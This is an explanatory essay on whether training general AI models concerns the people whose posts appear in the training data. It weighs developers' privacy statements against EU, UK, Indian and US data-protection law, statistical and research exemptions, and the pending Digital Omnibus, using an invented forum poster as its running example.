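# Does training a general AI model concern the individuals in its data?

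## What does it mean to say that training does not concern individuals, and who says so?

Companies build general AI models, such as those behind the chat assistants ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, by training them on very large collections of text, images and other material. Much of this material comes from the public internet, where people write about themselves and each other. Whether training concerns those people, in the way that a medical file concerns a patient, is disputed in privacy law and ethics. Developers usually answer that it does not. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, writes in *Clear privacy choices, with protections built in*, its privacy page for ordinary users, that its models are "built to learn about the world, not about private individuals". On this view, training resembles a census, which collects answers from particular households in order to produce totals. A court in Cologne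 has accepted a version of this argument, and Japan's parliament wrote one into its data protection law in 2026.

### The claim in four companies' words

In *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed*, as the page stood in July 2026, OpenAI acknowledged that its training data "may incidentally include personal information", since so much online content is about people. It listed public forums, blogs and posts among its sources. It also wrote that models may learn from personal information how names and addresses work in language, and may learn to recognise public figures.

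That last concession is an exception to the claim. A model that can recognise a politician has learned something about a particular person, so the claim can hold at most for private people, and the consumer page limits it to them by using the word "private". The line between private and public people is also less clear than it seems. OpenAI adds that ChatGPT's answers may include information about people who appear many times on the public internet, and gives public figures as its example. A private person whose story spread across many websites would also fit that description.

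OpenAI has also changed its wording. The 30 April 2025 version of *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* said that the company did "not intentionally collect personal information for the purpose of training" and used training data "solely" to develop capabilities such as prediction and reasoning. OpenAI had removed both phrases by July 2026. It gives no reason on the page, and the change may only reflect legal caution. Still, the newer text is easier to defend, because a company that deliberately collects forum posts should expect them to contain information about people.

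Anthropic, which makes Claude, says nearly the same thing today. Its notice on model training, as of December 2026, says that when it gathers material it is "not looking for information about particular individuals", though some of the material will contain names, contact details or biographical facts. On its help page *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?*, Anthropic says it does "not actively set out to use personal data". According to the notice, it uses personal data only to help its models learn about language and how to respond to it. But the notice also explains that the first stage of training teaches a model "basic facts about the world", and some of those facts are about people.

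The fullest statement of the view that training does not concern individuals is in Google's *Generative AI and Privacy* (2024), a working paper for policymakers. Google described training as "agnostic" about whether the data is personal, and argued that developers use the data to find patterns and do not process it "specifically about or in relation to a particular individual". It also admitted that "personal data is key to training models to understand language", because a model that writes about an event has to get the names right. In the account of legal grounds in its current *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, updated in August 2026, Google states that it processes publicly accessible information to develop machine learning and names its legal ground for doing so, but does not make the 2024 argument there.

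Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, made this claim in June 2024, when it wanted to train on Europeans' public posts. In *Building AI Technology for Europeans in a Transparent and Responsible Way*, Fratta (2024) wrote for the company that it trains its models to recognize patterns such as colloquial phrases and local references, "not to identify a specific person or their information". Four days later, Meta announced a delay at the request of the Irish privacy regulator. The following spring, it planned to start on 27 May 2025 and leave out anyone who objected (Fortune, 2025). On its current page about training data, Meta says its datasets may include names and other details that people share publicly, and it does not repeat the sentence about patterns.

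So OpenAI and Anthropic make the claim in their present policies, while the clearest versions from Google and Meta date from 2024.

### One post, one training step

The claim is partly about how training processes a text. In an invented example, a woman named Ines Harrow posts on a health forum under her own name about living with epilepsy. A developer's crawler, a program that copies web pages, collects the thread, and her post enters a training set.

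Software first cuts the post into tokens, short chunks of text that are often a word or part of a word. The model is a huge set of numbers, called weights, together with code that does arithmetic with them. Given the opening tokens of a passage, the model outputs a probability for every token that could come next. OpenAI gives the example "Instead of turning left, she turned", after which a trained model should favour "right" or "around". In Harrow's post, the passage might be "I was nineteen when I had my first", followed by "seizure".

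The training program then scores the prediction. The usual score, the loss, is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. If the model gave "seizure" a probability of 0.01, the loss is about 4.6; at 0.5 it is about 0.7. Calculus yields, for each weight, the direction in which a small change would reduce the loss, and the program moves each weight slightly that way:

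new weight = old weight − (learning rate × slope of the loss with respect to that weight)

The learning rate is a small number that keeps the steps short. In practice the program averages the slopes over a large batch of texts before it changes anything, so each step reflects Harrow's post and many others. Then it takes the next batch.

Google's word "agnostic" fits this procedure well. The formula contains no term for people, and the program applies it the same way to a diagnosis, a recipe and a line of code. Harrow's share of the data is also tiny. OpenAI says in a disclosure under California law that its datasets contain trillions of tokens. If a dataset contains ten trillion tokens and her post is 200 tokens long, the post makes up one part in fifty billion.

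But the same formula rewards predicting this particular text, token by token. If the forum prints her name above the post, the training step makes "epilepsy" very slightly more probable near "Ines Harrow". Whether any of that effect survives training on trillions of other tokens is an empirical question, which researchers study as memorisation.

Developers also try to reduce the amount of personal information in the data before training starts. OpenAI (2025) says it leaves out websites that mainly aggregate personal data, removes duplicates, and runs a tool that detects and masks personal details. It also says it does not index the data by person or link it to anyone's identity. In Harrow's case, the tool might mask her name but leave her story in the data. Such filters miss some personal details and remove some data that isn't personal. Google found that one type of identifier it considered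 removing had the same format as the coordinates of a box, so the filter would have removed useful geometry from the data.

### When information relates to a person

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, replaced a 1995 directive on 25 May 2018. It covers the processing of personal data. Processing means almost anything one can do with information, including collecting and analysing it. Personal data is information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. The phrase "relating to" matters here because the developers' claim sounds very much like a denial that the training data relates to anyone.

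The leading case on those words is *Peter Nowak v Data Protection Commissioner* (2017), decided by the Court of Justice of the EU. Nowak, a trainee accountant in Ireland, failed an exam and later asked the institute that set it for all the personal data it held on him. The institute withheld his exam script because it did not consider the script personal data. The Irish regulator agreed with the institute, but the Court did not. It held that information relates to a person when it is linked to that person "by reason of its content, purpose or effect", and that Nowak's script was linked to him in all three ways. His answers showed what he knew and how he thought, the institute had collected them to judge him, and the result could affect whether he entered the profession.

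The judgment gives developers some support. The Court contrasted an exam, which aims to establish how one specific person performs, with a representative survey, which seeks information "independent of that person". Training looks much more like the survey, because developers are not assessing Ines Harrow individually.

The "or" is a problem for this argument. Because Nowak's script had every kind of link, the Court did not have to decide what happens when the purpose link is missing. But the Article 29 Working Party, then the joint advisory body of European regulators, had already taken the position that one link is enough, in its guidance *Opinion 4/2007 on the concept of personal data* (2007). In the passage that Korff (2014), a professor of international law, quotes from it, the content link exists whenever the information describes somebody, "regardless of any purpose" of the data controller,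 who decides why and how to process the data. A post in which Harrow describes her own epilepsy is about her, whatever a developer wants it for.

A September 2025 judgment points the same way. It concerned comments that people had submitted to an EU banking authority, which passed them on to the consultancy Deloitte. According to its press release, the Court of Justice of the EU held that personal opinions are "necessarily closely linked" to whoever expresses them, so a regulator need not examine the comments' content, purpose or effect to conclude that they relate to that person. This is relevant to training data because much of what people post online is opinion. The case arose under the separate privacy rules for EU institutions, but the Future of Privacy Forum's *Rethinking Personal Data* points out that the Court reads "personal data" the same way in those rules and in the GDPR.

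Developers avoid linking texts to identities, but this does not help the argument much either. In Nowak's case, the Court of Justice of the EU found it irrelevant whether the examiner knew whose script it was, because the institute could easily look it up. In Harrow's post, the name is in the text itself unless the filter catches it.

Purtova (2018) raised a serious objection to so broad a test in *The law of everything*. She argued that if information can relate to a person through its purpose or effect, the spread of sensors and analytics will soon make almost all information personal data, and the law will apply to everything. Developers may understandably feel that the law covers word prediction only by accident. But her objection is strongest for information with only a remote link to anyone, such as weather readings from a smart city, whereas a named woman's account of her seizures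 is a very clear case of personal data.

### What a purpose is, and what an interest can justify

If the training data is personal, the developer's aim still matters, but under a different rule, purpose limitation, which the GDPR takes over from the old directive. A controller must collect personal data for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes, and may not then process it in a way incompatible with them. A purpose is whatever the controller wants to achieve with the data, even if the controller doesn't want to find out about anyone. "Training a general model" is a purpose, so a developer with no interest in Harrow still has to state it and justify it. The directive treated further processing for historical, statistical or scientific purposes more leniently if safeguards were in place, which is one reason the comparison with statistics is so useful to developers.

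A controller also needs a legal ground. Consent is one, but asking everyone who ever wrote on the internet is not practical. OpenAI, Google and Meta all rely instead on legitimate interests, which allows processing that is necessary for an interest of the controller or a third party, unless the interests or rights of the person concerned outweigh it. People can object, and the controller must then show compelling reasons to continue.

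By relying on legitimate interests, the developers accept that training processes information relating to people, since a company that processed no personal data would need no legal ground. They argue instead that the processing affects those people only slightly, which is a much better argument than denying that it happens. If nobody is looking for Harrow, and nobody will make a decision about her based on her post, then she has less to weigh against the developers' interests.

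EU governments want the law to recognise legitimate interest as a ground for AI specifically. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. A new Article 88bis would state that developers may process personal data to build and run AI on this ground, according to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), a German news report. It is not law yet, and the European Parliament expects to settle its own position only in February 2027. The privacy group noyb calls the plan "digital expropriation" and objects in *AI* (2026) that companies' interests would in effect win automatically, with no real safeguards added. The governments kept the GDPR's definition of personal data, as White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, rather than declaring that training data relates to nobody.

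### Four things the claim can mean

"Training does not concern individuals" is really several claims, and people on both sides slide between them.

The claim that training does not concern individuals can mean that training is not directed at any particular person, as in Anthropic's "not looking for". It can also mean that the finished model holds patterns and no information about particular people. Fratta meant this in denying that a model is "a database of each person's information", and OpenAI means it when it calls its models "learning machines, not databases". A third meaning is that neither the data nor the model is used to act on particular people. The companies say this when they give assurances that they build no profiles from training data and contact nobody. Google more or less says it too when it recommends that privacy rules concentrate on AI applications, where it sees more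 potential for harm than in training. The fourth meaning is moral, that nobody is wronged by having their data serve as one sample among many. Developers rarely spell this out, but the other three claims would not be very reassuring without it.

Under the legal test, a true claim about aim would remove the purpose link between Harrow and her post, and a true claim about use would remove the effect link, but the content link would remain. The claim about product concerns the weights, which are a separate object, so it could be true without changing the status of the post used in training.

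The claim about aim can be true when the claim about product is false, and vice versa. Suppose a developer copied the forum only for its everyday language, but forty other sites had reposted Harrow's story, and the finished model completes "Ines Harrow has" with "epilepsy". The claim about aim is true, but the claim about product is false. Or suppose a developer picked the forum because it wanted a model that could identify which of the named members were ill, but trained it so cautiously that the model retained nothing from any single post. Then the claim about aim is false, because the developer was seeking information about Harrow and the other named members, but the claim about product is true, because the model contains nothing about her.

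The claim about use can be false even when the other two are true. A model with no trace of Harrow's post may still have learned, from thousands of posts like it, how people write when they live with seizures and medication. If an employer pastes in some of her emails and asks whether she is likely to have a neurological condition, the model can apply that general pattern from training to the emails the employer supplied. Conversely, a model that does contain her diagnosis might only ever be used to translate machine manuals, so nobody would use it to act on her.

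The moral claim could be false even if the other three were true, because Harrow might still have a complaint. She wrote for other people with epilepsy, and a company used her writing, without asking, to build something it sells. Facts about weights cannot settle whether that wrongs her. The other three claims could also be false without anyone being wronged. For example, Harrow could be a patient campaigner who gladly agreed to the training of a model that can give her name and story and refer journalists to her.

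## Why does the law treat statistics as not being about individuals, and does training fit?

European data protection law has treated statistics leniently for decades. A statistical office may gather personal data without stating its exact purpose, and may reuse data that somebody else collected for another reason. But courts and lawmakers attached conditions to this leniency, and a developer who compares training to a census has to accept them too.

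### The German census judgment

West Germany planned a census for 1983 that would require residents to give their names, addresses, religion, jobs and qualifications or risk a fine. After citizens complained, the Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the First Senate of 15 December 1983* recognised a right to "informational self-determination", meaning that people decide, in principle, who learns what about them and how others use that information.

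The Court then held that when the state uses information about someone as an individual, for instance to assess taxes, the legislature must specify the purpose precisely, and officials may not stockpile data for undefined purposes. The Court found this rule unworkable for statistics. Nobody running a census can list every question planners will later use it to answer, so the purpose has to stay open.

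Developers similarly can't list everything people will do with a general model. But the Court also relied on the state's need for reliable figures to make social and economic policy. It allowed compulsory statistics only to support public functions, so a company that sells a chat assistant would need some other justification.

The Court allowed the purpose to stay open but required strict protection of the data in return. Officials had to keep answers confidential, store names and addresses separately, delete them as soon as possible and guard against anyone reversing the anonymisation. The legislature also had to consider whether a question could stigmatise people (the Court's examples included the mentally ill) and whether anonymous collection would work just as well.

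The Court upheld the census questions, subject to better safeguards, but struck down several rules on sharing the answers. One of these let municipalities compare census answers with the civil register and correct the register. The legislature had seen the danger and forbidden officials to use the information against the person concerned, but the Court held that this ban was not enough. Registration offices shared their data with other authorities, so citizens could not foresee who would use their answers or why. This weakens the case of developers who mainly promise not to act on individuals, because the Court also wanted the data kept apart.

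The Court upheld a rule that let statistical offices give data to researchers, partly because scientists are generally "not interested in the individual person". Anthropic makes a very similar statement, that it is not looking for information about particular individuals. However, the rule covered only data without names and addresses.

The judges called a census an interference with people's rights that people had to tolerate because it served an overriding public interest. Developers have an easier case in one respect, because nobody forced Ines Harrow to describe her epilepsy on a forum. But Harrow may never learn that a crawler copied her post, whereas people who filled in a census form knew that someone was collecting their answers.

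### Individual use and collective use

The best argument that statistics are not about individuals comes from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, which adopted a non-binding recommendation on personal data in statistics in 1997. Its *Explanatory Memorandum Recommendation No.R (97) 18* (1997) distinguishes individual use of personal data, which aims to learn or decide something about a particular person, from collective use, which uses the data only to produce a combined, anonymous result. In collective use, individuals supply the information but are "not regarded as significant in their own right". The memorandum even argues that statistics need not be balanced against people's interests, because statistical processing does not harm those interests. The danger, it argues, is that someone diverts the underlying data to another use.

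Several details of the memorandum help developers. The recommendation covers private companies as well as official statisticians. A statistical result can be an answer to a question, such as whether diet causes an illness, and not only a number. The "population" a statistician studies can consist of newspaper articles. Learning which words tend to follow which others in a huge collection of texts fits this description fairly well.

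But the drafters also considered whether statistical work should fall outside data protection altogether, since its purpose and results are impersonal, and they called that conclusion "premature". Officials might be tempted to use the data for decisions about individuals, and readers can identify individuals from some published results. The Council of Europe also worried that companies would come to treat data collected for statistics as "simply commercial goods".

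The drafters regarded anonymisation as the main protection. Statisticians largely achieve it by separating names and other identifying details from the rest of the data. Organisations often add functional separation, meaning that the people who handle statistical data work apart from those who keep files on individuals and make decisions about them. Data may move from administrative files into statistics, but never back. EU privacy regulators took up functional separation in 2013 and read it broadly. They wanted safeguards against decisions about individuals, even favourable ones, whether made by the organisation that compiled the statistics or by anyone else.

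Developers can meet part of the recommendation by keeping training data away from staff who handle customer accounts. OpenAI says it does not index the data by person, which would also help. Other parts are harder to meet. Where an organisation reuses existing data and people have a right to object, as is the case for developers relying on legitimate interests, the drafters required it to inform people properly, respect any objection and leave out sensitive data. Harrow's post is about her health, so a developer following the recommendation would have to leave it out, even though the drafters thought statistics harmless in themselves.

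### The conditions in current law

Under Article 5(1)(b) of the European Parliament and Council's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), an organisation that reuses personal data for statistical purposes does not breach purpose limitation if it applies the safeguards in Article 89. Article 89 also allows lawmakers to restrict some individual rights, such as access and objection, where those rights would seriously impair the statistical work. The organisation still needs a legal ground for processing the data, so calling training statistical would not replace legitimate interests as that ground.

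The definition is in one of the recitals, the introductory notes that courts use to interpret the articles. Recital 162, which activeMind.legal reproduces on its page *Recital 162*, contains two conditions:

- **Condition on results:** the processing produces aggregate data, and the result is not personal data.
- **Condition on use:** nobody uses the result or the underlying personal data "in support of measures or decisions regarding any particular natural person".

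The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but for years only the recital explained what counted as statistical. The UEA Law School gives the example of a university team that analyses identifiable survey answers about students' mental health but publishes only percentages, and could not be sure whether its work qualified. Section 67 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, in force since 5 February 2026, amended the law itself to include a definition. India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act (2023) also has an exemption for statistics, in section 17(2)(b), and Japan has written its own exemption specifically with AI in mind.

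| | EU | UK | India |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the result be aggregate and non-personal? | Yes | Yes | No such condition |
| What must stay out of decisions about individuals? | The data and the result | The data and the result | The personal data |
| Whose use counts? | No limit stated | The controller's | No limit stated |
| Decisions about whom? | Any particular person | People whose data the controller processed | The person the data relates to |
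| What does the organisation gain? | Easier reuse; lawmakers may restrict some rights | Easier reuse, with exceptions | Exemption from the Act, if it meets prescribed standards |

These differences matter for general models. Suppose again that an employer pastes Harrow's emails into a model and asks whether she has a neurological condition. Under the EU wording, the employer's use seems to count against treating the training as statistical, because the recital does not limit whose use of the result matters. Under the UK wording, only the developer's own use counts, so the employer's question would not by itself make the training non-statistical. The UK definition also leaves out decisions about people whose data the developer never processed, such as a job applicant who has never posted anything online.

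The Indian exemption is even less strict about results. A model that reproduced Harrow's diagnosis could in principle qualify, as long as nobody used her data to make a decision about her and the developer met the government's standards.

Section 86 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* makes up for some of the looser wording elsewhere in UK law. It treats statistical processing as lacking proper safeguards if the processing is likely to cause substantial damage or distress to a person whose data it involves. Processing meant to support decisions about such a person also lacks proper safeguards, unless it is for approved medical research.

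How much developers would gain from the statistical label depends on where their data comes from. According to the government's explanatory notes to the *Data (Use And Access) Act 2025*, an organisation that receives personal data for the first time is not reusing it, even if someone else collected it for another purpose. So under UK law a developer that crawls Harrow's forum would not need the special rule on reuse. A company that trains on its own users' posts or chats might need it, but could not rely on the statistical route if it had originally collected the data on the basis of consent.

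A company with several aims can't call them all statistical either. Under Article 89(4) of the GDPR, quoted in Istanbul Bilgi University's *Scientific Research GDPR Benchmark* (2021), the restrictions on people's rights apply only to the statistical part of what an organisation does. If a company used the same chats both to train a general model and to personalise its assistant for each customer, the restrictions wouldn't apply to the personalisation.

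### Can commercial data analysis be statistics?

Legal scholars debated a version of this question before chat assistants existed. In *Regime Change?*, Mayer-Schönberger and Padova (2016) argued that big-data analysis, the search for patterns in very large datasets, can count as statistics under the GDPR. The older documents give this view a good deal of support, because under them private bodies can do statistical work and need not know in advance what they will find. EU regulators had also accepted in 2013 that website analytics and market research could have a statistical purpose.

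The main answer to this view is the condition on use. Companies usually look for patterns in order to act on them, often in ways aimed at particular customers. The regulators had therefore said that if a company only wants to detect trends, functional separation may be enough to make the reuse compatible with the original purpose. If it wants to predict the behaviour of individual customers and act on the predictions, it would almost always need those customers' consent.

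For example, a pharmacy chain might discover from its sales records that people who buy a certain drug often buy sleep aids too. Using this pattern to decide how much of each to stock is statistical, but using the same pattern to send Harrow a voucher for sleep aids is not. This distinction seems right to the extent that Harrow can tell from the voucher that the company has drawn a conclusion about her, whereas the stock order affects her no more than anyone else. Mayer-Schönberger and Padova can therefore be right about the analysis even if the exemption doesn't cover everything a company does afterwards.

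### Named records and a statistical aim

A case about a German register shows what a statistical aim can justify. Heinz Huber, an Austrian, moved to Germany in 1996 to work as an insurance agent. A federal agency entered him in a central register of foreign nationals, with his name, date of birth, marital status, passport details and movements in and out of the country. Germany kept no central register of its own citizens. Huber asked the agency to delete his data in 2000, and it refused. The government defended the register partly by arguing that it used the data for statistics.

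In *Heinz Huber v Germany* (2008), the European Court of Justice accepted that member states may measure population movements but held that they need only anonymous information to do so. Storing individualised records in a register like Germany's for statistical purposes could not "on any basis" be considered necessary. The Court was more willing to accept named records for administering the right of residence, provided that the register held only what this required and that centralising it made the residence rules easier to apply effectively.

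So the impersonal aim made the named records harder to justify. An immigration office needs to know who Huber is to decide whether he may stay, but a statistician can count Austrians without identifying him. A developer with no interest in Harrow has the same problem, because it has to explain why it needs her name next to her diagnosis.

Google argued in its 2024 paper that a model needs personal data to understand language and get names right. This is a good reason to keep the names of presidents and novelists, because a model that did not know them would be much less useful. It is a weaker reason to keep Harrow's, because a model would learn just as much about how people describe seizures if a developer replaced her name with an invented one. But it is hard to do this reliably across trillions of tokens without also replacing names that should stay. Masking tools of the kind OpenAI describes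 attempt it, but imperfectly.

*Huber* is a limited precedent for training because it concerned a permanent register that officials could consult, and a legal ground for public tasks. The European Court of Justice did not bar statisticians from ever handling names, which census offices routinely do while checking their returns. The case bears most directly on stored copies of training data, which a developer may keep long after a training run. The GDPR now requires a similar assessment before any reuse of data for statistics. Under Recital 156 (reproduced on Mishcon de Reya's page *Recital 156 UK GDPR*), the organisation must first assess whether it could achieve its purpose with data that does not identify people.

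### A census table, a regression and a general model

Applying Recital 162's conditions to three kinds of result helps show how far the analogy goes. The numbers below are invented.

Suppose a census table shows that 310 of a town's 40,000 residents have epilepsy. It easily meets the condition on results, since nobody can tell from it whether Harrow is one of the 310. But if the table also breaks the figures down by age, village and occupation, and one cell contains a single 34-year-old teacher, her neighbours may work out who she is. The Council of Europe warned about such small cells, and about results in which one person dominates the group. Statistical offices can deal with both problems by merging or withholding cells. The table meets the condition on use if the town uses it only to decide whether to open a clinic.

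A regression is a formula that predicts an outcome from several characteristics. Suppose a health agency uses data on 50,000 people to predict how many days someone will spend in hospital each year:

predicted days = b₀ + b₁ × age + b₂ × number of medicines + … + b₉ × (ninth characteristic)

The agency chooses the ten coefficients, b₀ to b₉, that minimise the total squared error. Ten numbers can't hold the records of 50,000 people. A person's leverage measures how much their record matters. It is how much the prediction for that person changes when their recorded outcome changes by one day. Leverage lies between 0 and 1, and its average is the number of coefficients divided by the number of people, here 10/50,000 = 0.0002. If Harrow's leverage were average and the agency had recorded ten extra hospital days for her, the formula's prediction for her would rise by 0.002 days.

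A regression can reveal one person's data, just as a small cell in a table can. If one of the characteristics is a disease that only Harrow has, her leverage is 1 and the formula reproduces her hospital days exactly. Otherwise, a regression of this size meets the condition on results about as well as the census table does.

The condition on use is harder to meet. The agency can use the formula to plan how many beds a region needs, but an insurer could put Harrow's characteristics into the same formula to set her premium. On the strict reading, the insurer would be using a statistical result to support a decision about a particular person, even if her record had never been among the 50,000.

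That reading may be too strict. Insurers have long priced policies with mortality tables, and it would be odd if a table stopped being statistical when an insurer used it. Recital 162 also allows statistical results to serve other purposes later. Under a narrower reading, only the producing organisation's own use of the result and its intentions would matter, which is roughly what UK lawmakers chose. Developers have good reason to prefer this reading, but the EU wording does not clearly support it.

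Training a general model resembles fitting the regression, because in both a program adjusts numbers to reduce prediction errors over a large dataset. But the general model has far less data for each number adjusted. The agency had ten values for each person, or 500,000 in total, which is 50,000 per coefficient. A model with 100 billion weights trained on ten trillion tokens has only 100 tokens per weight. Nobody can therefore rule out by counting alone that the model retains Harrow's post, as they can for the data of most people in the regression, though the count doesn't show that the model does retain it. Experiments are needed to find out whether models retain such posts, and whether the weights would then count as personal data is a further legal question.

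Public figures are a clearer problem for the analogy. If one person dominated a cell in a table, a statistical office would withhold that cell. Developers want their models to be able to name the German chancellor, so a general model does not fully meet the condition on results even when training works as intended.

Training also fits the condition on use poorly. Like a statistical office, which can't stop an insurer from reading its tables, a developer can't watch everything its customers do with a model. But census tables are ordinarily used for planning, while an assistant mostly answers one person at a time, often about that person's own life. A user who asks whether she should stop driving after a seizure wants help with a decision about herself, and the developer sells the assistant knowing that people will ask such questions. The help may benefit her greatly, but the regulators' 2013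 reading covered favourable decisions too.

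## Do research exemptions support the claim or undercut it?

Data protection law also treats scientific research leniently, and developers can plausibly say they do a great deal of it. But lawmakers can relax the rules for research for two reasons. They may think a study of many people isn't really about any of them. Or they may think it is about them, but is valuable enough to go ahead without asking each person, as long as safeguards such as ethics boards or coded records protect them. An exemption supports the claim that training concerns nobody only if lawmakers had the first reason.

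### What the GDPR counts as science

The GDPR relaxes purpose limitation for scientific research on the same terms as for statistics. It does not define scientific research, although a recital calls for a broad reading that includes technological development and privately funded work.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the joint body of European privacy regulators that succeeded the Article 29 Working Party, proposed a more detailed test in April 2026. The EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes* (2026), a draft open for comment until June, reserve the special rules for research that is "genuinely scientific" and set out six factors for recognising it. For a company that trains a general model on web pages, the factors give a mixed result:

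| Factor | What the EDPB looks for | A company training a general model |
|---|---|---|
| Method | A systematic approach, with a hypothesis or, in exploratory work, a stated objective | Systematic, but the objective is usually a more capable product |
| Ethics | The ethical standards of the field, including the idea of consent to take part | People whose posts a crawler copies have not agreed to take part |
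| Verifiability | Methods, data and conclusions open to criticism, with allowance for trade secrets | Companies publish some results but rarely the training data |
| Independence | Qualified researchers who are free to choose their questions and publish | Staff are well qualified, but their employer sells the model |
| Objectives | An aim of adding to society's knowledge and wellbeing, possibly alongside profit | Arguable |
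| Contribution | Potential to add to scientific knowledge or apply it in new ways | Usually easy to meet |

The EDPB presumes that a project with all six features is research. If some are missing, the organisation has to explain why the project is still research, and most commercial developers would have to do this. A university that trained a model to study memorisation, and published its data and methods, could much more easily show that its project was research. The university and the commercial developers would use the same training procedure, so the procedure can't determine whether training is research.

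One of the EDPB's examples is a problem for developers. A retailer analyses its online sales to learn what kinds of customers it has, what they buy and how often they return. It is interested in groups rather than particular shoppers, but the EDPB concludes that this is not scientific research, because marketing staff do the work, nobody outside the company sees the results and the only aim is commercial. If the research exemption existed because studies of groups don't concern individuals, the retailer should have qualified for it.

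### What researchers gain and what they owe

Researchers who do qualify can skip the usual compatibility test, because the law presumes that their purpose is compatible with the original purpose of collecting the data. The EDPB gives the example of a private institute that collects public social media posts to study a dialect, then reuses them to develop an app that helps people spell it. This is fairly close to training a language model. The institute still needs a legal ground, but if it relies on legitimate interests, the social value of research counts heavily in its favour.

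Researchers can also refuse a request for erasure if deleting the data would seriously impair the research. They may not have to notify everyone individually. According to the law firm blog Inside Privacy (2026), the draft includes an exception for cases where notifying very many people would take disproportionate effort, though regulators intend to read it narrowly. This exception would be useful to a developer that crawls the web.

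In return, researchers must anonymise the data if they can still do the research that way. If they can't, they should pseudonymise it, which means replacing names with codes and keeping the key separately. They may use directly identifying data only where this is strictly necessary and proportionate. The EDPB's *Scientific research* (2026), a factsheet for researchers, suggests they ask themselves, "Can we achieve our research goals without knowing exactly who these individuals are?"

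A developer with no interest in Ines Harrow has to answer yes, at least for her. Its lack of interest is therefore again a reason to remove her name, as in *Huber*. The EDPB's optional safeguards also include a promise that the results will not be used to influence or affect the research participants, directly or indirectly. The developer of a public chat assistant could hardly promise this, since Harrow may use the assistant herself.

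Her post is also about her health. To use health data, researchers need an additional exception, such as explicit consent, a specific law or the fact that the person manifestly made the information public. Harrow may well have done that if the forum was open and she knew it. But the EDPB wants researchers to check a platform's settings and who posted the information, which is hard to do for billions of pages.

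These rules reflect the second reason for exempting research. The people in the data keep their legal protection, and the safeguards partly make up for the control they lose.

### Evaluating a model and training one

The EDPB's draft does not address whether training a general model can be scientific research. Its only AI example is a start-up that works with a university to study bias in generative models, with ethical review and a peer-reviewed paper. In a submission to the consultation, *Comment on Guidelines 1/2026 on Processing of Personal Data for Scientific Research*, Manab (2026), a doctoral researcher in Madrid, objects that this example covers evaluating a model but not training one. Manab points out that training determines which personal data a model takes in and may retain, and that the first, largest stage of training usually aims at general capability rather than testing a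 hypothesis.

Manab also worries that companies can make up for weakness in one factor with strength in another. For example, an ethics board can approve a study's protocol without reducing the company's stake in the outcome. This is a fair criticism, although the draft does require a company that misses a factor to justify itself. Manab's other complaint, that the draft has no rule for reassessing a project when the organisation behind it changes, seems harder to answer. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that came close to building highly capable AI first. Manab points out that its 2026 principles contain no such promise. A regulator might judge the company's independence differently in those two years.

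Industry has the opposite complaint. The Centre for Information Policy Leadership (CIPL), a think tank partly funded by a law firm and more than 80 companies, argues that the EDPB narrowed the GDPR's deliberately broad concept of research by adding requirements that are not in the GDPR, such as peer review and independence. In its *Response by the Centre for Information Policy Leadership* (2026), CIPL asks the regulators to accept iterative AI research, in which hypotheses change as the work proceeds, and to recognise patents and industry benchmarks as ways to make results verifiable.

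CIPL has a point about the recital, which mentions neither peer review nor independence. But CIPL also describes proprietary model development as part of the "corporate product roadmap". If that is accurate, researchers at these companies are not really free to choose their questions, as Manab suspects. Even if CIPL were entirely right, developers would only come under the research rules and their safeguards, which would not establish that training concerns nobody.

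### A definition in the Digital Omnibus

EU lawmakers may soon settle what counts as research. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a definition in the Digital Omnibus, the package of amendments that also contains the planned article on AI. *What Counts as Scientific Research?* (Wyber, 2026) quotes its opening: "any research which can also support innovation, such as technological development and demonstration". The research must add to scientific knowledge or apply existing knowledge in new ways, aim to increase society's knowledge and wellbeing, and follow the ethical standards of its field. It may also serve a commercial interest.

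This would suit developers much better than the EDPB's draft because it omits verifiability and independence, the factors that commercial training meets least well. It does not mention AI, but some members of the European Parliament want to add that training AI systems can be research, while others, on the far left and far right, want to exclude such training. The two members leading work on the file also disagree. According to Wyber, Aura Salla follows a standard international definition of research and development, whereas Marina Kaljurand would limit research to autonomous work in the public interest.

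EU governments changed their position more than once while negotiating in the Council. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, found that an early compromise seemed to drop the definition. Later the Presidency, the member state that chairs the talks, proposed a new definition based partly on the EDPB's draft. According to its note to the other Council members, this version includes independence, verifiable results and a systematic method, so it would restore the requirements that the Commission left out.

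The text that the governments agreed on 21 October 2026 appears to keep a definition of research. In its *Position Statement on the Digital Omnibus* of 27 November, Science Europe, an association of research organisations, welcomes the progress in that text but asks for a definition that also recognises basic, exploratory and reproducibility research. Rijo (2026) reports in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* that members of the Parliament have tabled more than 1,000 amendments to the package, so the definition may still change.

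### Who is a human subject?

American research rules come closer to the developers' claim, because they allow a study to use information about people and still have no human subjects. The main rules, known as the Common Rule, apply to research that federal agencies carry out or fund. Most commercial training therefore falls outside them, but they have shaped how American universities think about research on people.

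The Common Rule defines research as a systematic investigation designed to develop or contribute to "generalizable knowledge", meaning findings that hold beyond the people or organisation studied. A hospital that only wants to shorten its own waiting times is not doing research in this sense. A general model generalises to sentences it has never seen, but a company that trains one to sell it is not necessarily producing findings for anyone else. Developers have opposite incentives in Europe and the United States, because the research label brings relief from ordinary rules in Europe but can bring extra duties under the Common Rule, such as review by an ethics board.

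A human subject is a living individual about whom a researcher does one of two things:

- obtains information by intervening in the person's life or interacting with them, and then studies it;
- obtains, uses, studies, analyses or generates identifiable private information about them.

Private information includes what people do where they can reasonably expect nobody to observe or record them. It also includes what they provide for a specific purpose and can reasonably expect will not be made public, such as a medical record. If Harrow's forum was open to everyone, her post probably isn't private information, so a researcher who copied it would not be studying a human subject.

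The Common Rule also exempts some research that does involve identifiable private information. Researchers can reuse such information without consent if it is publicly available. They can also reuse it if they record it in a way that does not readily reveal who the people are, and do not contact or try to re-identify them. The exemption for public information does not prohibit contact or re-identification.

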